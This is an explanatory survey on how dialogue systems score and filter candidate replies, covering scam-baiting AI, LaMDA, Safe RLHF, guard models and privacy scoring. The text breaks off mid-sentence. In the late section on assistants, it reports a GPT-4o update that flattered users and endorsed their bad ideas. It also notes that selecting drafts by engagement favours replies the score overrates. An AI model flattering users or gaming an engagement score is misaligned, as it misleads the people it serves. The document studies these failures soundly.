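# Scoring and filtering candidate replies in adversarial dialogue: engagement, harm and privacy

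## What the system has to decide at each turn

Some dialogue systems use a language model to write several candidate replies to each message. They score each draft on the qualities the designer cares about, discard the drafts that look too dangerous and send the best of the rest. The method suits conversations in which the counterpart (the person or program on the other side) may be hostile or lying, since one careless message can do damage that later messages can't repair. But the scores conflict, because a reply that keeps a hostile counterpart talking, or gives a user exactly what they asked for, often also reveals too much.

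### One turn of a scam conversation

Suppose that, with a user's consent, an AI has taken over their chat with a scammer to keep the scammer busy. After a few messages about a problem with an account, the scammer asks for the user's bank details, and the AI drafts three candidate replies. The dull draft is "Hmm, not sure." In the lively draft, the AI says that this sounds serious and asks the scammer to explain again what the user needs to do. In the leaking draft, it says that the user may already have sent part of the bank details and offers to send that part again.

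These replies and their scores are worked examples from *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2025). The engagement score (E) estimates how well a reply keeps the counterpart talking. The harm score (H) estimates the damage it may do, including any loss of privacy. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Draft | E | H |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.1 | 0.1 |
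| Lively | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Leaking | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The leaking draft contains no digits, and a search for account numbers or other personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and addresses, might well pass it. The draft is still harmful because it implies that the user has an account, has been willing to share it, and will probably do so again if pressed. The system therefore needs a graded estimate of harm as well as a pattern search.

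The procedure for the turn then has five steps:

1. **Draft.** The model generates several candidates for the same turn. Hossain and colleagues use five.
2. **Score.** Each candidate gets an estimate of engagement and an estimate of harm.
3. **Filter.** The safety filter removes every candidate whose harm score exceeds the harm threshold (δ), which Hossain and colleagues set at 0.4.
4. **Rank.** A utility function, a formula that turns several scores into one number, puts the surviving candidates in order.
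5. **Send or fall back.** The top candidate goes out. If the filter has removed everything, the system needs a fallback reply, a safe default such as a request to repeat the question.

Here the filter removes the draft that leaks information, and the ranking puts the lively draft above the dull one. The lively reply makes the scammer explain everything again. This procedure chooses only the next message. Whether the counterpart is really a scammer and whether the conversation should continue are separate decisions.

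### When the drafts force a choice

This example is easy because any sensible rule would pick the lively draft. It does as little harm as the dull draft and is more engaging, and it is as engaging as the leaking draft but does less harm. It is therefore the only member of the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another.

If the model fails to write a lively draft on some turn, the front consists of the dull draft and the leaking draft. The designer must have decided in advance how much harm to accept for a given gain in engagement.

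One way to decide is a penalty. The simplest version subtracts harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from engagement:

$$\text{score} = E - \lambda H$$

The dull draft then scores $0.1 - 0.1\lambda$ and the leaking draft $0.9 - 0.5\lambda$. The scores are equal at λ = 2. The leaking draft wins below that value (at λ = 1, by 0.4 to 0), and the dull draft wins above it. Under a penalty, enough engagement can always outweigh a given amount of harm.

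A constraint instead sets a limit on harm and rejects every reply above it, however engaging the reply is. A limit of 0.4 rules out the leaking draft, whatever the weight.

Penalties and constraints each have a weakness. A penalty is only as good as its weight, and an inflated engagement score can offset a reply's extra harm. A constraint accepts harm scores of 0.01 and 0.39 alike but rejects 0.41, so a small scoring error near the limit can change the decision. Hossain and colleagues combine the two by filtering replies with a hard constraint, then penalizing any remaining harm in their utility function.

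### Two settings

In the scam conversation, the system protects its user from a hostile third party. Keeping the scammer engaged is useful because it wastes their time, and perhaps because a talkative scammer reveals methods that help detect the next one. The scammer's satisfaction doesn't matter, and the replies don't have to be true or useful, since a little confusion helps.

The same procedure can run inside an ordinary assistant, but with different roles. The user is the counterpart and may also be the adversary, for instance someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon or a stranger's home address. Safety competes with helpfulness, which benefits the user, who is presumably honest in most conversations.

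A bad reply harms different people in the two settings. In the scam setting, it mainly harms the user, who may lose money or have their identity stolen, but it can also affect relatives (one of Hossain and colleagues' sample replies mentions a son in New York). In the assistant setting, it mostly harms third parties when someone uses the answer against them, and sometimes the user, as when the request concerns self-harm.

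Needless caution can also do harm, and the settings differ more sharply here. If the scam-baiter discards a harmless draft and sends "Hmm, not sure" instead, the scammer gets slightly bored. If an assistant discards a harmless answer, an honest user goes without help. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper about the assistant setting, therefore reports separate refusal rates for requests that deserve refusal and closely matched requests that deserve an answer, with 1,539 prompts of each kind. On the harmful requests alone, a model that refused everything would look perfect, even though it helped no one with the benign ones.

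In the scam setting, the system may mistake an innocent person for a scammer. Supreme Lab's demonstration, on the project page for its scam-baiting system, follows a "family emergency" scam in which a supposed grandchild greets a grandparent, mentions money problems and then asks repeatedly for money. At that point the AI steps in. A real grandchild in trouble could write much the same messages, and the AI would then be stalling a relative. Hossain and colleagues first assumed that whoever started the conversation was the scammer. Their revised system scores both sides and activates the AI only for the participant with the higher risk score. The user can also switch the AI off at any time.

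### Where the scores come from

Scores can come from a pair of learned models: a reward model, which estimates how good a reply is, and a cost model, which estimates how harmful it is. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences between replies, learns a single reward. *Safe RLHF* (2023) split this into reward and cost, on the grounds that pursuing helpfulness often works against reducing harm. Raters compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each set of comparisons trained its own model.

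The cost model learns from two kinds of label: which of two replies is safer, and whether each reply is safe at all. In the notation of *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the training loss for one pair of replies is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the cost, $y_w$ is the more harmful reply and $y_l$ the safer one. The label $s$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful reply above that of the safer one. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. This makes zero a natural boundary, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via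 Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a reply as safe only if its cost is zero or less. A cost score can take any value, unlike a harm score between 0 and 1, so a threshold set for one can't be used for the other.

*Safe RLHF* then trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible while its *average* cost stays under a limit $d$. This is a constraint in a looser sense than the filter in the scam example, because a few harmful replies can hide behind many harmless ones. It also turns into a penalty once training begins. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that the training procedure actually works with as the average of

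$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - d\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward. The difference from an ordinary penalty is that nobody fixes λ by hand. The training procedure adjusts it as average harm changes, so that the limit, and not a guess at the right weight, governs the trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this still gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will respect the limit. A cap on average harm is one form of what engineers call a risk budget, and it need not involve retraining: *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights alone and makes the trade between reward and cost while the model is generating its reply.

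The other common source of scores is a guard model, a classifier (often itself a language model) that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard labels both prompts and replies and names the category of any violation. WildGuard, an open moderation model, classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. The policy can be adapted to the task. Hossain and colleagues used thirteen general rules, on matters such as violence and privacy, and added three for scam-baiting, which forbid the AI from impersonating real people or authorities, insulting or threatening the scammer, or sharing user data. A guard model can also supply a graded score, since the relative probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" show how close the decision was.

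All of these scorers make mistakes. A false positive is a harmless item that the scorer flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Crude tools produce many false positives. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) acknowledges, for example, that a list of offensive words can flag innocuous replies. A stricter threshold generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and either number alone can be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama Guard to detect scams in one set of simulated phone calls, it caught every scam but also flagged about 95% of the legitimate calls. That test used whole conversations, but a filter for single replies can fail in the same way.

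### From LaMDA to the scam-baiter

Filtering candidate replies before ranking them predates the scam-baiting system. Google did this in LaMDA, a family of dialogue models that the Gemini line has since replaced. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) credits earlier dialogue systems with using separate components to catch unsafe output, but it gives the whole rule for filtering and ranking.

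The LaMDA team first had crowdworkers talk to the model in three ways: naturally, about sensitive topics, and while trying to make it break its safety rules. Other crowdworkers then judged the replies, and a reply counted as safe only if at least two of three raters cleared it on every safety objective. The team fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings, so the same model generated the candidate replies and scored them. Predicting a rating took little extra computation, because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply and needed only a few more tokens (the word-pieces in which a language model handles text).

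At each turn LaMDA dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A sensible reply fits the conversation and does not contradict what came before. A specific reply would not fit equally well in many other conversations. An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity. Sensibleness gets triple weight only because that worked well in practice. Specificity and interestingness are included so that dull replies don't get the highest score. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a trivial program that scores 70% on sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok".

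LaMDA uses safety only as a threshold and leaves it out of the ranking formula, so a candidate that barely clears the threshold beats a perfectly safe one if its quality is slightly higher. LaMDA's definition of quality also doesn't include engagement in the scam-baiter's sense, which is drawing the other person into further interaction. Thoppilan and colleagues wanted interesting replies, and kept that aim separate from engagement of this kind.

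The scam-baiting system appeared in the privacy journal PoPETs as *AI-in-the-Loop* (2026), by Ismail Hossain, Sai Puppala, Md Jahangir Alam and Sajedul Talukder, of the University of Texas at El Paso and Southern Illinois University Carbondale. It aims to protect people while a scam is in progress on a messaging platform, whereas most defences only warn beforehand or analyse afterwards. It has four components. A detector keeps a running estimate of how likely the conversation is to be a scam. If the user agrees, a generator takes over and drafts replies in the voice of a plausible victim. A scoring and filtering stage chooses among the drafts. Federated learning keeps the models up to date. Each user's device trains on its own conversations and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server, which averages them, so the raw chats stay on the device. The team built the system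 on guard models, including Llama Guard, and fine-tuned each of them to detect scams, write replies and score them. As in LaMDA, the same model can therefore write and grade the drafts, so it may miss harms in its own drafts that it never learned to recognise.

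## Measuring engagement

In the worked example, the lively reply and the leaking reply both had an engagement score of 0.9. A score like that is useful only if it estimates something the counterpart will do. Researchers have used engagement to mean at least four things: the chance that the counterpart replies again, the number of turns the conversation lasts, the time it takes, and the information the counterpart gives away. These don't always rise and fall together, so a designer has to pick one before training a model to predict it.

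### What the score can stand for

Hossain and colleagues define E as the likelihood that the scammer will continue interacting. *Predictive Engagement* (Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues, 2019) defines engagement with ordinary chatbots in much the same way, as a user's inclination to keep talking to the system.

Testing a prediction that a scammer will reply requires deciding how long to wait. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed five months of email between real scammers and a system built on ChatGPT. In about half of the conversations that got going, the scammer went silent for more than a day and then wrote again. In 13.5%, the silence lasted more than a week. A one-day limit would therefore count many ongoing conversations as over.

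The number of turns is closely related. If every message has the same chance $p$ of drawing a reply, the expected number of further replies is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 4 when $p$ is 0.8 and 9 when $p$ is 0.9, so a small improvement in each message makes for a much longer conversation. But nobody knows the turn count until the conversation is over, which makes it awkward for scoring a draft. It can also mislead. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition, measured engagement by turns and total duration, and Ghazarian and colleagues object that a long conversation may only mean that the two sides had trouble understanding each other. (A scam-baiter would be delighted with that, of course.)

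Time matters in scam-baiting because a scammer who is busy with a machine has less time for real victims. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022), which describes an automatic scam-baiting system for email, justifies the practice on these grounds. But elapsed time is a poor measure of the scammer's effort. The longest conversation in Siadati and colleagues' data ran for 139 days and contained 20 messages, and the scammer presumably spent most of those days on other people. The amount the scammer writes may be a better measure. Scammers averaged 632 characters per message, against 152 for the system's side, although the scammers probably pasted some of their text from a script.

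Information is the most concrete of the four. Scammers need somewhere to receive the money, often a "mule" account in another person's name. A bank that learns of the account can flag or close it. Siadati and colleagues measure the share of conversations in which the scammer reveals such an account, and the number of turns this takes. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who bait tech-support scammers, reports that they try to keep the scammer talking, avoid detection and collect data that the authorities can use.

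### How the scam-baiter gets its score

Hossain and colleagues' fine-tuned guard models output the engagement score as text. Part of the models' training data comes from ConvAI, a chatbot competition in which volunteers talked to bots, and sometimes to each other, over Telegram and Facebook. ConvAI supplies 13,124 pairs of messages, each labelled 0 or 1. DailyDialog supplies 300 open-domain dialogues rated from 1 to 5. Hossain and colleagues converted ratings of 3 or more to 1 and lower ratings to 0.

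The ConvAI labels measure the engagement of individual message pairs only indirectly. Participants rated the engagement of whole conversations from 0 to 5. Ghazarian and colleagues copied each conversation's rating onto every message pair in it, then split the ratings into engaging (above 2) and not engaging. As a result, a dull remark in an engaging conversation is also labelled engaging.

Ghazarian and colleagues had no public data with engagement labels for single messages, so they copied each conversation's label to its messages. To check these labels, they had crowdworkers rate 297 message pairs individually. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, and their average rating over a conversation correlated at 0.85 with the conversation's own score, which suggests that people can judge engagement one message at a time. The copied labels, however, correlated with the individual ratings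 at only 0.60. That is enough to train a rough scorer, but it leaves plenty of room for error when choosing between five drafts for the same turn.

The labels are also imbalanced. Of the 13,124 pairs, 10,122 have a rating of zero. After the split, about 79% count as not engaging, so a scorer that gave every pair that label would be right about 79% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues added 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, which came with engagement scores. The average scores are nearly identical across conversation types, at 0.64 to 0.66 for each of the eleven scam types and 0.65 for the harmless conversations. Individual scores may still vary in a useful way, but they are not based on the behaviour of real scammers.

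The definition concerns the scammer's next move, but Hossain and colleagues prompt the model to estimate how engaging the reply is, from 0.0 for low to 1.0 for high. A model can do that without predicting what the scammer will do. The paper's examples show how loose the concept is. In one sample output, a user who hands over an account number gets an engagement score of 0.95. Another example uses almost the same reply to illustrate *low* engagement, because the user shows no interest in the scammer's story. Both readings make sense, but they can't both be the likelihood that the scammer continues.

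Hossain and colleagues tested their federated models with a different formula, which adds points for a reply's length, the variety of its words and the presence of a question mark. The formula doesn't take the scammer's message into account, so an irrelevant question gets the same bonus as a good one. Ghazarian and colleagues had criticised an earlier measure of this type because a long reply may make no sense and a system that asks no questions can still be interesting.

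One of the fine-tuned guard models produced an average engagement score of 36.4 for one group of conversations, on a scale with a maximum of 1. It looks as if the model didn't follow the scale or a program misread its output, though Hossain and colleagues take the score as a sign of highly interactive content. A system that ranks replies by E should reject out-of-range values before they reach the formula.

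### DialogRPT as an outside measure

To avoid relying only on the system's own scores, Hossain and colleagues also scored its replies with DialogRPT, a family of ranking models from Microsoft Research. Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained these models on 133 million pairs of Reddit replies from 2011 and 2012 (*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, 2020).

Some members of the family predict how people will react to a comment: how many direct replies it will get, how long the exchange after it will run, or how many more upvotes than downvotes it will collect. Popular threads and early comments attract more of everything, so Gao and colleagues compared only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other. If $h^+$ is the model's raw score for the reply with more feedback and $h^-$ its score for the other, training minimises

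$$-\log\frac{e^{h^+}}{e^{h^+}+e^{h^-}}$$

The models' rankings are sensible. Given the comment "I love NLP!", they rank "Me too!" last, and the one that predicts the length of the exchange favors a reply that invites discussion of how NLP works.

Hossain and colleagues used a different model from the family, human-vs-rand, which was trained to distinguish the real reply to a comment from a randomly drawn one. It therefore mostly detects relevance. "Not interested" is a relevant answer to a message about a lottery prize, but it will probably end the conversation. The models trained on direct replies or on the length of the exchange would have been closer to what Hossain and colleagues wanted to measure.

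Adding the same amount to both $h^+$ and $h^-$ leaves the result of the training formula unchanged, so training determines the order of replies to one message but not their overall level. These scores can therefore rank five drafts for the same turn, but averages across different conversations are hard to interpret, including the DialogRPT scores that Hossain and colleagues report for their test sets.

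### What keeps a scammer writing

People in a chatbot competition want a pleasant conversation, but a scammer wants money and will put up with a lot of tedium to get it. Labels from friendly chat might therefore fail to predict what keeps a scammer talking, or even predict the opposite.

The best evidence on engagement comes from a live experiment in *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (Bajaj and Edwards, 2023). In April and May 2023, Bajaj and Edwards contacted 819 scammer addresses and randomly assigned each to one of three reply strategies. One prompted ChatGPT (then using GPT-3.5 Turbo, long since superseded) to play a dull, gullible person who asks follow-up questions. Another gave ChatGPT a few exchanges by human scam-baiters to imitate. The control, taken from *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, identified the type of fraud and picked a human-written template at random.

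Scammers at 286 addresses answered. Bajaj and Edwards discarded 32 conversations that seemed to come from autoresponders, which take a scammer no effort, and kept the other 254. The table gives replies per address on the assumption that the addresses were split equally, with 273 for each strategy.

| Strategy | Conversations | Replies | Replies per conversation | Median | Replies per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
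| ChatGPT with instructions | 93 | 501 | 5.39 | 3 | 1.84 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 88 | 314 | 3.57 | 2 | 1.15 |
| Templates | 73 | 276 | 3.78 | 2 | 1.01 |

ChatGPT with instructions did best on every measure. On average, 2.8 days passed between a scammer's first and last replies to it, about twice as long as with either alternative. The medians show that a few long conversations account for much of its lead.

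Of the other two strategies, templates drew slightly more replies per conversation than ChatGPT with examples, but slightly fewer per address contacted, because fewer scammers answered them at all. The count per address is the fairer comparison, because replies per conversation can make a strategy look better than it is when only the keenest scammers answer it.

Comparisons between deployments are even riskier. The same templates started conversations with about 7% of the scammers contacted in the earlier study, but 27% in this one. Bajaj and Edwards replicated the template system exactly, so something else must have caused the difference, and they suggest the season as one possibility. An engagement figure from a new deployment therefore means little without a control running at the same time.

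The conversations suggest that friendly chat is a poor guide to engagement with scammers. Both versions of ChatGPT saw only the latest email, so they kept asking questions that the scammer had already answered. A volunteer in a chatbot competition would presumably mark that down, but here it kept conversations going, and several scammers carried on while plainly annoyed. Those who quit usually did so because ChatGPT accused them of fraud or announced that it was an AI language model, though one scammer insisted that there was no such thing. Seeing only the latest email also meant that the system couldn't produce a copy of the first one when a suspicious scammer asked for it.

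Some lessons from friendly chat probably carry over. Gao and colleagues found that questions lead to longer exchanges on Reddit, and the most successful strategy here included instructions to ask them. But this is far from showing that a score trained on ConvAI can pick the reply a scammer will answer.

It would be fairly easy to test whether E predicts which messages scammers answer, because Bajaj and Edwards published their conversations, which show whether each message their system sent drew a reply. Hossain and colleagues used these conversations to study the fluency and speed of their own replies, but they don't report this test. The data also give a rough idea of what a calibrated score would look like. If the chance of another reply were constant within each strategy, the averages above would imply 0.81 for ChatGPT with instructions, 0.72 for ChatGPT with examples and 0.74 for templates.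 In ConvAI, only 21% of the message pairs count as engaging.

### Getting information from the scammer

Siadati and colleagues studied a system with a more definite goal. It wrote to 2,638 scam addresses, and 1,285 scammers (48.7%) replied. About half of the addresses that didn't reply were already inactive. The resulting conversations averaged 13.4 messages, with a median of 9.

Scammers revealed a mule account in 466 conversations, or 17.7% of all the addresses contacted, which is the safest figure to use. Siadati and colleagues also report a rate of about 32% among scammers who answered, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36%. They elsewhere count 509 successes in 1,599 conversations. Half of the disclosures came within 8 turns and 3.3 days.

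Successful conversations averaged 23.4 messages and unsuccessful ones 6.9, and Siadati and colleagues conclude that sustained engagement is important. It is less clear that longer engagement causes success. A longer conversation gives the scammer more chances to reveal an account, but an eager scammer will also write more and reveal more. Since disclosure took about 10 turns on average, many of the successful conversations must also have continued well after the disclosure.

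A change in how the system worked shows that length and information do not always change together. For 120 days, a person checked each of the system's replies but sent it unedited. For another 34 days, operators could edit the replies before sending them.

| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per answered conversation | 14.2 | 11.7 |
| Days per answered conversation | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| Accounts revealed, share of all addresses | 17.8% | 17.3% |
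| Average days until disclosure | 8.9 | 3.8 |

With editing, conversations had fewer turns and lasted fewer days, but the system got almost the same result when measured by accounts. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the editing period was shorter, which left less time for slow conversations to develop and could explain part of the difference in days. Still, a system that ranked replies by expected conversation length would have learned to avoid the kinds of changes the operators were making.

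Other systems are designed to draw out information during the conversation. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), the language model plays someone who is keen to make money but inexperienced with digital payments. When the scammer proposes moving to another app, the model won't agree until the scammer has listed the apps they use and given at least one other username or number. It then insists on WhatsApp and makes excuses for not using the others, such as a forgotten password or a full phone. The stalling is mainly meant to make the scammer reveal more contact points, though it also takes up time. Siadati and colleagues also cite Puppeteer, which combines a language model with a scripted plan for the dialogue. In controlled tests it scored 68% on extracting information, against 50% for language models without the plan.

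People often do part of the filtering. *Anansi* (2026), a system that talks to job scammers by text message, WhatsApp and Telegram, gives each conversation an invented victim with a detailed personal and financial background. Its operators monitor the replies and step in when one looks suspicious or artificial. Results from such a system reflect the combined performance of the model and its operators, so a designer can't use them to judge how well the model would do alone on a user's phone.

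### When the counterpart is the user

All of these systems take up an adversary's time. In an assistant, replies that score high on engagement may be bad for the people it should serve.

Chai Research, which runs a platform for chatting with AI characters, published an early example. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signals collected automatically from user behaviour, then used it to reject low-scoring drafts before a reply was sent. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users a day, this increased average conversation length by up to 70% and user retention by more than 30%. This is stronger evidence that reranking drafts can change people's behaviour than anything in the scam-baiting literature. But neither number measures whether the users were better off, since a lonely person who can't stop chatting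 and a happy one who enjoys it would both raise the average.

Approval can mislead in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Small trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

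Thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation are different measures of engagement, but both reflect what the user likes at that moment. A reply that flatters the user or encourages a bad plan can therefore do well on both. Generating several replies and sending the one with the highest score makes this worse, because the selection favours replies that the score overrates.

### Choosing a measure

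In the scam setting, a higher engagement score mostly benefits the scammer's other potential victims. The user in whose name the conversation is held gains much less from a twentieth turn, and is the one harmed if a reply reveals something private. The harm score and the decision about when to stop therefore have to account for the user's interests.

The chance of another reply within a fixed period is a reasonable engagement score. A system can estimate this chance for each draft and check the estimate afterwards, as long as the training data come from real scammers. The designer should then judge the system by how many accounts scammers reveal, or how much they write, per address contacted, and compare the result with a control running at the same time. Once a scammer has revealed the information sought, further turns add risk for a much smaller benefit.

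Engagement scores would conflict with privacy even if they were more accurate. A scammer who has just received half of an account number has a strong reason to write back, so replies that leak private information will often deserve a high score. The score of 0.95 for the sample reply with the account number may well have been correct.

For an assistant, the chance of another reply is the wrong target. A turn count ranks a conversation where the user has to ask three more times above one where the user gets a complete answer and leaves, even though the second served the user better. Whether the user finished the task, and whether they still think the answer was good a week later, are slower and more expensive to measure, but they are much closer to what the user wanted.

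## Measuring harm and privacy loss

A designer can check an engagement score within weeks by seeing whether the scammer writes back, but can't check a harm score this way. If a reply reveals a real account number, the theft may come months later, and the user may never connect it with that message. A harm score therefore depends on someone's judgement of what could go wrong.

Hossain and colleagues define H broadly, as the risk that a reply shares sensitive information, reinforces the scammer's story or encourages further manipulation. But their scoring prompt specifies only an engagement score, a PII risk score, a yes or no on whether the reply contains PII, and a list of the PII types. They call the score they apply their 0.4 limit to a "Harm/PII risk score", so H seems to have been mostly a privacy score in practice.

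A system can score privacy loss by searching for personal details, weighting each type of detail for sensitivity, or judging whether the recipient should have the information.

### Finding personal details

The simplest scorer searches for patterns in the text. A US social security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, and an email address has an @ sign in the middle. Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a program can rule out about nine in ten random numbers. Names and places have no fixed format, so finding them takes named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that refer to people, places or organisations.

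Microsoft's open-source Presidio tools do both. They also check nearby words, since nine digits near "social security" are probably not an order number, and they give each match a confidence score. The score estimates how likely the match is to be correct, not how much damage the information could do. A designer who used it as H would rate a first name detected with confidence 0.95 as worse than a card number detected at 0.6.

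Hossain and colleagues describe a filter that combines named-entity recognition with masking. They trained their models partly on synthetic text from Presidio's research repository, which provides versions with the invented names, card numbers and social security numbers masked and unmasked. This training helps with details that have a recognisable form, but less with a reply such as "the yellow house opposite the fire station", which could lead a stranger to the door. The leaking draft in the worked example contains no details with a recognisable form, yet its H is 0.5.

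### Weighting each type of detail

A sensitivity weight fixes the problem with the first name. If $p_i$ is the detector's confidence in detail $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight for that type of detail, a simple privacy score is

$$H_{\text{privacy}} = \max_i \, p_i w_i$$

With a weight of 0.95 for card numbers and 0.2 for first names, the card number above scores 0.57 and the first name 0.19.

Hossain and colleagues have no explicit table of weights. Their models write a risk score for each reply, and the averages by type give the implied weights:

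| Type of detail | PII risk score |
|---|---|
| Social security numbers, card data, bank information | about 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Email addresses, account numbers | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| State names, callback numbers | about 0.4 to 0.6 |

The order looks sensible, and Hossain and colleagues take it as indirect evidence that the scores are reliable, but they did not check the scores against human labels. GPT-4o generated much of the training data, including risk scores, so the order may only reflect how GPT-4o scores risk.

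A more worrying flaw in the same training data is that the average PII risk is between 0.79 and 0.81 for each of the eleven scam types and exactly zero for the harmless conversations, because GPT-4o was prompted to write harmless conversations without any PII. A model could do well on this data by giving a high score whenever the conversation looks like a scam, regardless of what the reply reveals. Once the system is running, every conversation it scores looks like a scam. Consistent with this, replies from the fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 in a test on longer conversations had an average PII risk of 0.81, close to the training average and twice the supposed limit of 0.4.

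The scores by type also conflict with the paper's examples. Hossain and colleagues treat "My son lives in New York" as a minor leak that stays under the limit, but if the scorer classifies New York as a state, the score should be at least 0.4.

Even good weights would not account for combinations of details or for what the counterpart already knows. A full name, a date of birth and a home town may together get a caller through a bank's security questions when none of them would alone. Leaks that build up over several turns are a further problem. Disclosing a detail does little harm if the counterpart already has it. An email scammer knows the user's email address, so a reply that repeats it should score near zero, unless it confirms something the scammer was only guessing.

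### Real and invented details

A good scam-baiter gives out plenty of invented personal details. A reply containing the account number 12345678 loses the user nothing if the number is made up, but could cost them their savings if it is real. A scorer that sees only the conversation can't distinguish the two cases, because the text is the same in both.

Better fakes are harder for a filter to distinguish from real data. For example, a scammer can test a card number's check digit as easily as a filter can, so a convincing fake has to pass that test, and the filter then flags it as if it were real.

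Guard models may have a similar weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) showed several guard models requests for credit card details, a few words at a time, and tracked the probability of "unsafe". One version of the request gave the card a fictional owner, to test whether the guards used that context. In the ordinary guards, the phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. These were requests rather than replies, but a guard that reacts this strongly to a phrase is unlikely to take into account whose card details a reply contains.

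The system needs information from outside the conversation to tell the user's real details from invented ones. It could keep a list of the real details on the device and block any reply that matches one, but users will forget to list things, and the list is itself worth stealing. A list of permitted fictional details seems safer. The designer writes a fictional identity in advance, and the filter allows the details in it and treats any other personal detail as real until shown otherwise. The vict

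 backgrounds that Anansi's operators invent could serve as such a list. The invented details still need care, because a random phone number may belong to a stranger, who would then get the scammer's calls.

### Whether the disclosure suits the recipient

People often share sensitive facts without losing privacy, as when patients tell doctors about their symptoms or customers give banks their account numbers. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains this by defining privacy as a flow of information that fits the norms of its setting.

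A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence or with permission). *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tests language models by changing one parameter at a time, over 1,500 examples. In one case, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition and has Jordan's permission to share this. The person asking varies among a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger and a journalist. Pattern matching and sensitivity weights would give all five disclosures the same score.

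*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) reduces the decision about disclosure to two conditions. The context must call for the information, and the recipient's role must entitle them to it. If either condition fails, the right response is to withhold the information.

Impersonation scams fake both the context and the role that would justify sharing information. A story about a blocked account provides a reason to ask for bank details, and the scammer claims to work for the bank. A contextual judgement is therefore only as reliable as the system's estimate of who is on the other side. Once the detector has identified a scammer with high confidence, the system only has to check whether a detail is real, because a scammer is entitled to no true information about the user. Context matters more when the detector's confidence is low, as with a grandchild who may really need money. It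 also matters more in an assistant, where the same home address is fine in a delivery form but dangerous in an answer to a stranger.

Language models are not yet reliable judges of context. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises two earlier tests. In PrivacyLens, frontier models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions, and they often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question about it. Scoring drafts in a separate step may therefore catch disclosures that a model would make while writing. In CI-Bench, models could grasp a context but struggled when a conversation covered several topics or switched between them. This matters here because scammers switch topics on purpose. *IDP-Bench* covers information about other people, such as the son in New York, who has not agreed to any disclosure.

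Bigger models may not fix this. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a test of agents that work from a company's documents, in which neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solved the problem. Targeted training looks more promising. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used about 700 synthetic examples to train models to reason about what a task requires them to share. Inappropriate disclosure fell substantially while task performance was maintained, and the gains carried over to PrivacyLens. *Privacy Conductor* objects that such training offers no guarantee, because the model still decides what to disclose.

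There may also be no single correct score to learn. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites evidence that people often disagree about what violates privacy. It recommends satisfying the recipient while disclosing as little as possible, for example by replacing a specific fact with a vaguer one. For a scam-baiter, an invented fact meets both goals better than a vague one.

### Protecting the training data

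Hossain and colleagues also protect privacy through federated learning and differential privacy. Neither has any bearing on H.

In federated learning, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training text from the model updates that a device sends out, so Hossain and colleagues limit the size of the updates and add random noise to them. The noise is meant to provide differential privacy. In its basic form, this requires that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

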